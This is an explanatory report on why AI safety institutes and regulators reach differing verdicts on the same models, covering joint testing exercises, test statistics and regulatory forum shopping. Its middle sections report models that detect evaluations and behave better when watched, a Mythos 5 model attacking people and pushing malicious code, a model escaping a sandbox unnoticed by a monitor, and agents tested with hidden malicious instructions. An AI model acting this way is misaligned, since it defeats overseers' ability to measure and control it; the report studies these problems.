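AI safety institutes have studied their disagreements by running the same tests on the same models. Their international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has published three joint exercises.

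In the pilot, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all three gave the model eight worked examples and had it write out its reasoning. But the model scored 89.9 percent in Singapore's test, 94.8 in Britain's and 96.4 in the United States', according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The teams compared code and output logs and traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text the model could write. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent.

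The institutes then deliberately varied their prompts for SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. Its F1 score combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that the model finds.

| Institute | Worked examples | Written reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
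| United States | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

The American score is higher because the team spent extra time improving its prompt, not because either team made a mistake. It is closer to the best the model can do, while the British score is closer to what a casual user would get. A regulator worried about expert misuse would want the higher score.

The second exercise, published in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part (Australian Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

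The same nine members ran the third exercise, which tested agents, models that plan and use software tools to complete a task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which two unnamed models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly harmful, some hid a malicious instruction in material the agent had to read, and some were harmless but easy to handle carelessly. A model passed a harmful task only by refusing it, and failed a harmless one if it refused.

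The larger model passed between 33 and 57 percent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14 and 35 percent. The larger model had an advantage in English, but the smaller one did not. These differences are rough, because each model had one run per language and translation errors made some tools fail. A gap of two percentage points is about three tasks.

The exercise also compared how human annotators and two other AI models judged the same records of the agents' actions. One AI judge disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the humans, but they were stricter in Mandarin. One task asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the AI judges considered the request harmless. In other tasks, the agent began something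 harmful and then paused to ask a question. Humans counted that as a failure, but some AI judges passed it because the agent had not finished.

An institute that uses an AI judge could therefore rate a model as safer than an institute that uses human graders on the same records would. Human grading doesn't remove the problem, because the annotators sometimes disagreed with one another about whether an agent had done harm. In June 2026, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) published a further joint test of how agents leak data, partly because of such inconsistencies.

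The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity part of the third exercise. They gave two open-weight models ten attempts at each of 119 hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode, and then changed one setting at a time. Most settings mattered less than they had expected. Neither changing the agent's instructions nor removing one of its tools had a significant effect. Raising the text limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) produced almost no extra successes. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect, since both models did far worse on Cybench than on Intercode.

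Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, hurt one model and not the other, but the published accounts differ on which. The full report by Seah and colleagues names Model E, while the summary in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* names Model F. The full report is probably right, since it also explains that other settings kept Model F steadier by limiting how varied its output could be.

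Settings may matter more than these results suggest. Both models were weak at the harder puzzles, and UK AISI warns that a low token limit could hide the abilities of stronger models. Faults in the test environment also affected 13 to 40 percent of the tasks that the models failed, so the scores may have understated their abilities.

The number of attempts an evaluator makes can change its findings. On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 puzzles in some attempts but not in others, and Model E did so on 39. More worryingly, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts in the joint British and American assessment. If its true chance of success is 10 percent per attempt, an institute that tries once has a 90 percent chance of seeing no complete attack, and one that tries ten times still has a 35 percent chance.

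### The American evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi

In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost 35 percent less on average for the same results, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from the user's task.

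The finding on cost was different in CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4. The model was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model in the comparison, on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. The two evaluations compared different models, so they do not conflict, but the range shows that an evaluator could make DeepSeek V4 look cheap or expensive by choosing the benchmarks.

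Several organisations tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, and their conclusions seem harder to reconcile. Artificial Analysis, a private testing firm, ranked it second in the world, just behind GPT-5, according to Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025). CAISI tested it the same month and concluded that it still lagged behind leading American models. Vals AI, another private tester, gave it about 51 percent on its own index, which put it 26th of 34 models as of April 2026, according to the firm's page *Kimi K2 Thinking*.

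CAISI's detailed scores explain much of the difference. Kimi K2 Thinking got 93.1 percent on SMT 2025, a maths test, slightly ahead of GPT-5's 91.8. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, it was half a point behind. But on Cybench, a test of hacking, it scored 40 percent against GPT-5's 73.5, and it also trailed on software engineering. Such a model will rank near the top of an index that gives most weight to knowledge and maths, but lower on one that emphasises hacking and programming. The weighting may not explain the whole gap, because Pandaily also credits the model with strong agentic skills.

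The Vals ranking dates from five months after the release, when newer models had joined the list. The model's rank also varies by subject, from 8th of 41 on a case law benchmark to 61st of 101 on a coding one. The three testers measured different mixtures of skills at different times, so their rankings are compatible. Different scores on the same benchmark under the same settings would be evidence of a real conflict, though the 2024 pilot suggests checking the software first.

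CAISI also measured how often the model's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. They agreed about 26 percent of the time in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very rarely in Spanish and Arabic, so an evaluator who tested only in English would have found little. CAISI had enlarged its question set since its DeepSeek report, and it warns that the two reports' scores are not directly comparable. The US government regards a high score as a defect, but another government might be indifferent to it or even prefer it. Better methods could not resolve that disagreement about values.

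### Models that suspect a test

All these findings depend on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it does in ordinary use. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that it may not. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its models and found signs that they recognised a test in about 26 percent of the problems in one coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 percent of real conversations. OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research found that such awareness was at least partly a cause of a model's good behaviour. The model misbehaved covertly more often when they suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they introduced such reasoning.

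Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in testing minus its rate in ordinary use. In their example, a model schemes in 5 percent of test runs and appears to pass, because the limit for ordinary use is 10 percent. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 5 − (−20) = 25 percent, which is far above the limit, and more runs of the same test would not reveal this.

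Test awareness undermines clearances more than warnings. If an evaluator has seen a model carry out a cyberattack, the model can do it, whether or not it believed it was being tested. An estimate of how often a model misbehaves is less reliable, and a conclusion that the rate stays below a limit may be false.

The most recent British evidence is UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December. In 96 percent of the episodes in one test, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

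Mythos 5.2 may have changed its behaviour less often than the 96 percent figure suggests, since a model can wonder about a test and then act as it would have anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a figure that is closer to the effect. In 43 percent of the transcripts from Anthropic's audit, internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice by the model, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed, in direction or size. Without that estimate, nobody can convert Mythos 5.2's rate of misbehaviour in tests into a rate in ordinary use.

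Adding more evaluators doesn't solve the problem of models recognising tests. If the British, American and Korean institutes all use scenarios that the model recognises, they may all find the model safer than it is and treat their agreement as confirmation. If one of them builds a more convincing scenario, it may find the model more dangerous, and the others may think it has made an error. Outside testers also have less evidence than a developer that can examine its own model's internals. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they have recognised a test.

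The aftermath of the British Mythos 5 incident shows how hard the evidence is to interpret. Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. The answer matters to a regulator because improvements from training should carry over to ordinary use, while improvements that depend on detecting a test would not.

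In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to treat a model's attacks on people as important evidence even when its reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer might object that attacking people the model believes to be simulated is not dangerous, but their findings give good reasons to doubt this. In replications of the incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

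### Where the line falls

Most governments have not set a numerical limit for failure, so evaluators often judge a model by comparing it with other systems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that these baseline systems may never have been formally certified. The choice of baseline can also decide the outcome. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. A government that compares Kimi K3 with the American models may see little new danger, while one that compares it with GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model already available, may see a large increase.

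Even with a numerical limit, evaluators could disagree about what to count. UK AISI tested whether Mythos 5.2 could break out of a weakly protected sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach, without alerting a monitoring program. 凤凰网科技 reports that the model succeeded in 45 percent of the attempts it made. That figure excludes refusals, which accounted for 64 percent of its episodes. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in only about 16 percent of all episodes. It would then exceed a 20 percent limit if refusals were excluded, but not if they were included.

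Chance can also produce opposite verdicts. Suppose two institutes give the same model the same 200-item hazard test, with a limit of 20 percent harmful answers. The first institute counts 36 harmful answers, or 18 percent, and clears the model. The second counts 48, or 24 percent, and rejects it.

If we treat each answer as an independent draw, the standard error of a rate p from n answers is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the first institute this is √(0.18 × 0.82/200), or 2.7 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval (±1.96 standard errors) of 12.7 to 23.3 percent. The second institute's standard error is 3.0 points, and its interval is 18.1 to 29.9 percent. Both intervals include the limit. The standard error of the six-point difference is √(2.7² + 3.0²), or about 4.1 points. The difference is therefore about 1.5 standard errors, below the 1.96 usually required for statistical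 significance.

Suppose the model's true rate of harmful answers is 21 percent. Each institute then has about a 40 percent chance of counting 40 or fewer harmful answers and clearing the model. The chance that one clears it and the other rejects it is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 48 percent. If the true rate were 15 percent, they would disagree only about 4 percent of the time.

The calculation assumes that every question is equally likely to produce a harmful answer. If the model answered each question the same way every time, two correct runs of the same test would match exactly, and a six-point gap would have to come from the settings. Real models are somewhere in between, as the mixed results on about half of the Intercode puzzles suggest. If half the questions never produced a harmful answer and the rest did so 42 percent of the time, the average would still be 21 percent, but a gap of six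 points or more would arise by chance in about 10 percent of pairs of runs instead of 16 percent.

A longer test reduces the margin of error, but slowly. Getting it down to two points would take about 1,500 questions. If the model behaves better because it suspects a test, a longer test will only give the institutes a more precise measurement of how it behaves in tests.

With 200 questions, the whole confidence interval falls below the limit only if the result is 15 percent or less, and above it only if the result is 26.5 percent or more. Between those figures, the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof. On either institute's result, an authority that requires developers to show that a model is safe would reject this one, while an authority that must show danger before it can act would clear it. Two governments could agree about every answer the model gave and still reach opposite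 verdicts because they disagree about who should bear the risk of a mistake.

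## When does disagreement reward a developer for choosing a lenient regulator?

A developer gains from seeking out a lenient regulator only if that regulator's decision has effects outside its own country. This can happen when other countries accept its approvals, when the law makes it responsible for regulating a company's business in several countries, or when the product spreads across borders as soon as one country allows its release. Italy banned DeepSeek's chatbot and Spain did not, but this gave DeepSeek no reason to prefer either regulator, because approaching Spain first would not have got it into Italy.

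### What a developer can choose

A developer has some say over four things: its legal seat, its first market, its evaluator and the place where it publishes its weights.

A developer can benefit from being legally based in a country with a lenient regulator if the law assigns companies to their home authority, as the GDPR's one-stop shop does. The choice of country gains it nothing under the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, because the European Commission enforces those itself. The developer is also subject to its home government's powers, as Anthropic was when the US issued its order on Fable 5.

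Launching first in a lenient country mostly gains a developer time. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the Chinese company Baidu held back its ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while regulators completed a mandatory security assessment. A developer that starts in a country without such a review can earn money while it waits for approval elsewhere. It gains far more if the first country's approval also counts in other countries.

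The law lets some developers choose their evaluator. A notified body is an organisation that an EU member state has authorised to check products against EU rules. Under the AI Act's text before the 2026 amendments, shown on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the provider of a biometric system may "choose any of the notified bodies". A provider that has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards may instead assess its own system. The exception is systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities or for EU institutions, which a public authority checks. General-purpose models do not go through this procedure, though a biometric system built on one might.

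The AI Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under an authority's supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts "sandbox arbitrage", in which providers choose the national scheme they expect to be least strict. This prediction is based on other fields rather than on what AI companies have done.

A developer can decline voluntary testing by bodies such as UK AISI. Declining avoids a possibly embarrassing report but does not give the developer access to any market.

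Publishing the weights in a permissive country can gain a developer the most, because people everywhere can then download them.

### Ten regulators and one model

Suppose ten regulators test the same unsafe model and each wrongly clears it with probability 0.2. Suppose also that clearance by any one of them opens all ten markets, and that a developer refused by one can still apply to the others. If the regulators' errors are independent, the chance that all ten refuse the model is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. The unsafe model therefore has about an 89 percent chance of entering every market, even though no regulator has lowered its standards.

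If the regulators' errors coincide fully, either all ten clear the model or none does. The chance that at least one clears it is then 20 percent, and a second application is pointless. Real regulators are probably somewhere between this case and full independence, since they use some of the same benchmarks and a model may recognise all their tests. If they made one shared judgement half the time and independent ones the other half, the chance would be about 55 percent.

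If each of ten regulators independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing a sound model, a developer that needs every approval has a 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, chance of getting them all.

| Rule | Unsafe model enters all ten markets | Sound model enters all ten markets |
|---|---|---|
| One clearance is enough, independent errors | 89% | Almost 100% |
| Every clearance is needed, independent errors | About 1 in 10 million | 35% |
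| Either rule, errors coincide fully | 20% | 90% |

The most lenient regulator decides the outcome if the others recognize its approval, while the strictest decides it if the developer needs approval from all of them. If each regulator decides only for its own market, the unsafe model enters two markets on average and the sound model enters nine, regardless of the order in which the developer applies.

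The general formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N for N decision-makers who each err with probability p, comes from work on the unilateralist's curse, described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). In the paper's model, several people who all want the common good can each launch a project alone, and each makes an independent, unbiased estimate of its value. As the group grows, the average estimate becomes more reliable, but the highest estimate, which determines whether the project launches, rises further above the true value. The paper also describes the reverse case, in which any one member can block a project, as with the veto in the UN Security Council, and the same mathematics applies with the sign reversed.

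A developer is more likely to get an unsafe model cleared if it knows which regulator most often clears such models by mistake. Suppose one of ten regulators wrongly clears unsafe models half the time and the other nine do so a tenth of the time. If the developer may apply only once, its chance of clearance is 0.14 if it picks a regulator at random and 0.5 if it knows which one is most lenient.

Limiting developers to one application still helps a great deal. In the first example, it would cut the figure from 89 percent to 20 percent. The European Commission's *Annex VII* page sets out a similar rule, under which a provider applying to a notified body must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with any other. Read literally, this also bars the provider from trying another body after a refusal, though a revised application may no longer count as the same one.

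Bostrom and colleagues also calculate how cautious each decision-maker should be. In their example, the project's true value and the errors in estimating it both have a standard deviation of 1. Someone deciding alone should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero. That threshold rises to 0.54 if two people can each launch the project, and to 1 if four can. By the same reasoning, a regulator whose clearance opens ten markets should demand stronger evidence than one that decides only for its own market, if it cares about harm in the other nine.

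### When regulators choose how carefully to look

The ten regulators in the example had fixed error rates. Recognition may also change how much effort regulators put into their reviews. Aka's *Market approval and strategic interactions between neighboring countries*, a conference paper on medicines and pesticides, examines this question.

The model has two countries and one multinational firm with one product. The two countries' agencies first simultaneously choose the accuracy of their reviews. An agency's accuracy, p, is both the probability that it approves a good product and the probability that it refuses a bad one. An accuracy of 0.5 is equivalent to a coin toss and costs nothing, and each further improvement costs more than the last. The firm sees both agencies' choices and decides where to apply. The agency then reviews the product, and the firm sells it wherever it has approval.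 The firm knows that its product is good, but the agencies know only the probability q that it is.

A good product brings each country a benefit G, and a bad one does damage D. If a review of accuracy p costs c(p), a country that does its own review can expect welfare of

qpG − (1 − q)(1 − p)D − c(p).

Without mutual recognition, each agency raises its accuracy until the cost of a little more accuracy equals qG + (1 − q)D. It therefore reviews a product more carefully when a bad one could do more damage.

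With mutual recognition, the first decision binds both countries even if it is a refusal, so the firm cannot try again elsewhere as in the ten-regulator example. If a rule fixes the accuracy of both agencies, recognition is a clear gain because one review replaces two. If each agency sets its own accuracy, each would rather leave the review to the other, since its country gets the same protection either way. A firm with a good product prefers the more accurate agency when there are no fees, so each agency tries to avoid the application by being slightly less accurate than the other. Aka compares the result to a price war, with accuracy falling in small steps until the review has no expected benefit for the country that carries it out.

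Suppose good and bad products are equally likely, G and D are both 10, and a review costs 12.5(p − 0.5)². Each agency acting alone then chooses an accuracy of 0.9, pays 2 for the review and gains 2 after costs, so the two countries together gain 4. With recognition and accuracy fixed at 0.9, they pay for only one review and gain 6. If the agencies can choose their accuracy under recognition, it falls to 0.5 and the countries gain nothing. The firm also loses, because a good product's chance of approval drops from 90 percent to 50 percent.

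Undercutting need not end in random review, though Aka describes that as the general outcome. If D were 20, approving products by coin toss would do more harm than good, and the undercutting would stop at some accuracy above 0.5 by Aka's own condition. So accuracy should fall less for products that could do great damage.

Standards fall here even though the firm wants an accurate review and isn't shopping for a lenient regulator. The agencies undercut each other to avoid the expense of reviewing rather than to attract the firm. AI safety institutes could face a similar temptation, since testing a frontier model is expensive and an institute can read another's published results for free. The pressure on them is weaker than on these agencies, though, because they do not have to accept each other's conclusions.

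Aka then considers agencies that care only about fee income minus the cost of review and that compete for applications under mutual recognition. The first result, the worst in the paper, is that fees are zero and review is completely random, but Aka qualifies it. If most applicants have bad products, they benefit from errors, because a bad product gets through with probability 1 − p, so agencies attract them with cheap, lax reviews. If most applicants have good products, they benefit from accuracy, and a firm will pay for a stricter review as long as its better chance of approval is worth more than the extra cost. Competition then drives the fee down to the cost of the review but raises the review's quality.

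Competition for fees can therefore make review either laxer or stricter, depending on who applies. The closest counterpart in AI is notified bodies, which charge the companies they assess. A developer confident in its system has some reason to choose a demanding body, especially if customers know which certificates are hard to get. But this reasoning assumes that firms know the quality of their own product, and AI developers often don't know what their models will do in ordinary use.

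### The game between governments and companies

In Aka's model, the firm only decides where to apply. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, let the firm move its operations and governments respond. They describe a game in three steps, first within one country and then among several.

In the local version, a government decides whether to regulate a technology it thinks is harming its citizens. If it does, it normally starts with conduct on its own territory, where it has police, staff and information. Companies then comply, withdraw, or evade the rules by moving an activity to a country with lighter ones while still hoping to serve customers in the first country. The government then either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad.

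Evading a country's rules is difficult for a company with a factory or bulky goods, which a government can seize, but much easier for one that sells something intangible over the internet. Google, for example, scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence. European copyright law did not cover copying done in America, so Google could offer the service to Europeans without facing liability there for the scanning. Governments can respond by extending the reach of their laws. After a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which requires US companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever they store it.

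The local game can end in four ways:

- the government does not regulate, perhaps because policing evasion would cost too much;
- companies comply;
- some companies comply while others evade, and the government puts up with it;
- companies leave the market.

Lancieri and colleagues observe that evasion seems to be "relatively rare", even among companies that deliver digital goods. One reason is that companies expect the third step and see no point in moving if the law will follow them. This is plausible but rests on examples and reasoning, not on a count of cases.

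When regulation differs between countries, a company can share its gains from evasion with the country it moves to, through jobs, exports or taxes. That country then has a reason to keep its rules light, while people elsewhere bear some of the harm. Lancieri and colleagues cite Ireland as an example, and say that Luxembourg and the Netherlands matched its incentives. Other governments may respond by extending their laws abroad, agreeing on common rules, or using regulation to keep foreign products out. Overlapping laws make companies adapt products to each country and lose economies of scale. The result depends on the size of that loss and how far governments' preferences differ.

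| End-state of the global game | When it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Governments tolerate some evasion, and adapting products is cheap | Consumer protection |
| International harmonisation | Fragmentation is costly, and governments want similar things | Competition law, especially merger review |
| Brussels effect | Companies need scale, and other governments do not insist on different rules | USB-C sockets on iPhones |
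| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the loss of scale | Rules on online content |

Lancieri and colleagues expect AI regulation to fragment, with occasional bursts of harmonisation inside blocs of friendly countries, such as the United States and Europe. They expect neither global harmonisation nor a Brussels effect, because governments regard leadership in AI as too important to let a foreign power set the rules. They also warn that companies may play governments off against each other and start a race to the bottom, and they see early signs of such a race in the campaigns against privacy protection and AI safety laws.

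The events of 2026 fit this forecast fairly well. In its order on Fable 5, the US put national security ahead of the model's worldwide availability, and a few weeks later it tested Kimi K3 jointly with Britain. But a forecast of fragmentation with some cooperation is hard to contradict. The framework doesn't quantify the cost of moving or the loss of scale, so it can explain any of the four end-states after the fact. It is most useful for identifying what a developer has to consider before moving, above all whether the law of the country it leaves will still apply to it.

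### Laws that follow the product

An effects-based law applies to conduct that has effects in a country, wherever the company is based. Competition law has long worked this way in the United States and the EU, where authorities can prosecute a cartel that raises local prices even if its members made the agreement abroad. Radaelli (2004), in *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition*, explains that a company gains nothing by moving its headquarters, because a country's competition law covers every company that harms competition there. Fox (2000), in *Antitrust and Regulatory Federalism*, found only a "modest and marginal" race to the bottom in competition law, along with a race to the top.

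AI legislation has largely applied across borders from the start. Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers foreign providers and deployers of a system whose output is used in the EU. South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to systems abroad that affect Korean users or markets, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). An American developer that moved to Singapore would therefore still have the same duties in the EU and South Korea.

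Developers can still gain by moving some of their work. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions, so a developer can do that work wherever the rules are lightest. Copyright may give developers another reason to move. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but Lancieri and colleagues consider it unsettled whether that law covers training outside the EU. If it doesn't, a developer could train abroad and sell in Europe, much as Google scanned its books in America.

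Both openings concern how a company makes a model, not what the finished model does. Radaelli reports that Holzinger and Knill draw a similar distinction. They argue that product standards tend to rise and process standards tend to fall when cooperation follows an initial period of competition. A government can keep a non-compliant product off its market wherever it was made, but a rule on production mainly burdens domestic producers, who may leave. Relocating is therefore more likely to help a developer avoid rules on internal training and testing than rules on the chatbot that the public uses.

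Even when a law covers a foreign company, the regulator needs a way to enforce its orders, as Italy's dispute with DeepSeek showed. South Korea requires larger foreign AI companies without a Korean office to appoint a local representative. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, lists three thresholds, any one of which is enough: total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year, revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million), or an average of at least a million daily Korean users over three months. A small developer may fall below all three, and the Korean ministry would then have nobody in the country to deal with unless it had already fined the company for ignoring an order.

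### Why open weights need only one permissive country

A developer that sells access to a closed model must keep regulators reasonably satisfied in every country where it wants customers. But once one country allows a developer to publish a model's weights, people in every other country can download them. The 89 percent in the ten-regulator example could therefore apply even if countries had not agreed to recognise each other's decisions.

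Bostrom and colleagues make the same point about secrets. If several newspapers know something that would be harmful to print, it comes out once one of them decides that the public interest outweighs the harm, so the risk grows with the number of journalists who know. Similarly, the chance that someone publishes a comparable AI model depends on how many developers could do so from a country that permits it. A single permissive country may be enough if a capable developer is based there or moves there, but otherwise it makes little difference.

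Effects-based law formally applies to open weights, since a download counts as placing a model on the EU market. According to the European Commission, providers of models with systemic risk have the same duties whether or not the weights are open, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines. Providers of smaller open models may be exempt from some documentation duties and from appointing an EU representative, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A fine can hurt a developer with European customers or assets, but a developer with neither may ignore it, and it does not remove copies from people's computers.

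Developers can also shift responsibility by contract. Under the Commission's guidelines, as Freshfields explains them, a developer that supplies a model to a company outside the EU normally remains the model's provider if the company builds it into a system and sells that system in the EU. If the developer has clearly excluded such use, the company becomes the provider. A developer could therefore exclude the EU in its licence and leave the provider's duties to whoever brings the model in.

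Regulators elsewhere still have some power over a model whose weights are released in a permissive country. A bank or airline that uses the downloaded weights answers to a local regulator, so it has good reason to avoid a model its government has banned. The developer may also want to sell a hosted version in strict markets, which gives regulators there some leverage. Release in one permissive country makes the model available everywhere, including to people who intend to misuse it, but does not make it lawful in every product. Effects-based law therefore works better against commercial forum shopping than against dangerous capabilities in open weights.

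The home government can still prevent publication if it acts before the release. An export restriction on the developer would be enough, provided no comparable model is available from another country.

### What a race to the bottom requires

Radaelli describes a race to the bottom as a cycle of undercutting that leaves every country worse off than if they had coordinated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by undercutting the other, whether or not the other does the same.

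Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed research on labour rules, environmental protection, corporate governance and banking. They argue that a regulatory race occurs only if firms move across borders in response to differences in regulation and governments set their rules to influence those moves. Both conditions held only in rare circumstances. Where rules converged, the cause was more often deliberate harmonisation or imitation than a race. Radaelli's earlier review reached a similar view, quoting a survey of research on environmental rules which found that regulations "do not matter to site choice" because labour costs, access to markets and existing industry matter more.

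Much of that evidence comes from factories, which are expensive to move. An AI developer can more easily change the country from which it offers an API, so the older findings may underestimate its mobility, but its researchers, data centres and investors are harder to move than its legal address. A developer also needs to know which regulator is lenient. Radaelli notes that companies struggle to compare countries with very different systems, so tax competition may be stronger after partial harmonisation. Common AI tests could unintentionally strengthen competition between regulators in the same way, by letting developers see which authority accepts the weakest results.

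A developer's threat to move may be enough to win looser rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" would push AI development towards countries with minimal oversight. A government that believes this might relax its rules even if no developer leaves, and a study of relocations would miss that effect. Lancieri and colleagues attribute the California governor's 2024 veto of an AI safety bill partly to such pressure from technology companies. The case is ambiguous, though, because the companies appealed to the race for innovation, and a state may relax its rules to help its own industry win that race without trying to attract companies from elsewhere.

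Relaxing a rule does not always lower protection. The 2026 amendments to Article 2 of the EU AI Act let the Commission limit some duties for high-risk systems, but only where other EU product law protects people at least as well and overall protection does not fall. If the Commission applies this provision as written, it will remove duplicate requirements.

Standards can also fall because agencies leave the work to each other, as in Aka's model, but that is not a competition for developers. Forum shopping needs only the first three of the following conditions, while a race to the bottom in which governments compete to attract or keep developers needs all six:

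1. **Reach.** Developers can influence which authority decides, and its decision counts outside its own market.
2. **Visible differences.** Some authorities are more lenient than others, and developers can tell which.
3. **Movement because of the rules.** Developers move, apply or credibly threaten to leave because of that leniency, and not mainly because of taxes, staff or customers.
4. **A gain for the host.** The lenient country receives fees, jobs or tax revenue worth more to it than the harm it suffers itself.
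5. **Deliberate lowering.** Its government or regulator relaxes standards, or enforces them less, in order to attract or keep developers.
6. **Imitation by rivals.** Other governments lower their own standards in reply, instead of extending their laws abroad, refusing recognition or agreeing on a common minimum.

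## Did the GDPR's one-stop shop let companies choose their regulator?

The GDPR's one-stop shop makes forum shopping possible, because a company decides where to put its main European establishment. Most chose Ireland, but it is less clear that they did so because they expected lenient treatment. Many went there for tax reasons before the GDPR existed, and other national authorities have overruled Ireland in some of its largest cases. Companies have more clearly gained time. Since a 2026 judgment on OpenAI, they may also be able to stop investigations in other countries by opening an office in the one they prefer.

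### From investigation to decision

The one-stop shop covers cross-border processing, which means handling personal data through establishments in several member states, or through a single establishment in a way that substantially affects people in more than one member state. A company's main establishment is normally its central administration in the EU. If another EU office decides why and how to process the data, and can have those decisions carried out, that office counts instead. An establishment needs real activity and stable arrangements, so registering a company is not enough.

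A case then goes through these steps:

1. The authority of the country with the main establishment becomes the lead authority and the company's only official contact.
2. It investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
3. They have four weeks to object, with reasons. If nobody objects, the draft binds them all.
4. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to object again.
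5. If it rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute under Article 65, normally by a two-thirds majority. The lead authority must then adopt a final decision that follows the Board's.

Other authorities keep some powers. Under Article 66, an authority that sees an urgent need to protect people can impose provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months. If it wants lasting measures, it can ask the Board for an urgent binding decision. An authority can also handle a case that affects people only in its own country, or one that the lead authority declines.

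A company with no EU establishment, such as DeepSeek, has no lead authority, so every national authority can investigate and fine it. Arnal (2025), in *AI at Risk in the EU*, counts 46 authorities that could interpret the GDPR differently: 27 national authorities in the EU, 16 in the German states, and those of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. In July 2026 Italy's Garante fined the American company behind the chatbot service Character.AI €158,000, according to Borsa Italiana's *AI: sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI* (2026). The Garante's complaints included the company's delay in appointing an EU representative, which only companies without an EU establishment must do.

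A foreign developer would therefore have good reason to open a European headquarters even if all the authorities were equally strict, because it would deal with one of them instead of dozens, so a move to Dublin is not in itself evidence that a company wanted leniency.

### Ireland's record

Google, Meta, Apple, LinkedIn and TikTok have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the country's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads many of the GDPR's largest cases. Germany, France, Spain and Italy have formally expressed concern about the DPC's enforcement, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. Critics say the DPC is slow and goes easy on companies unless other authorities intervene.

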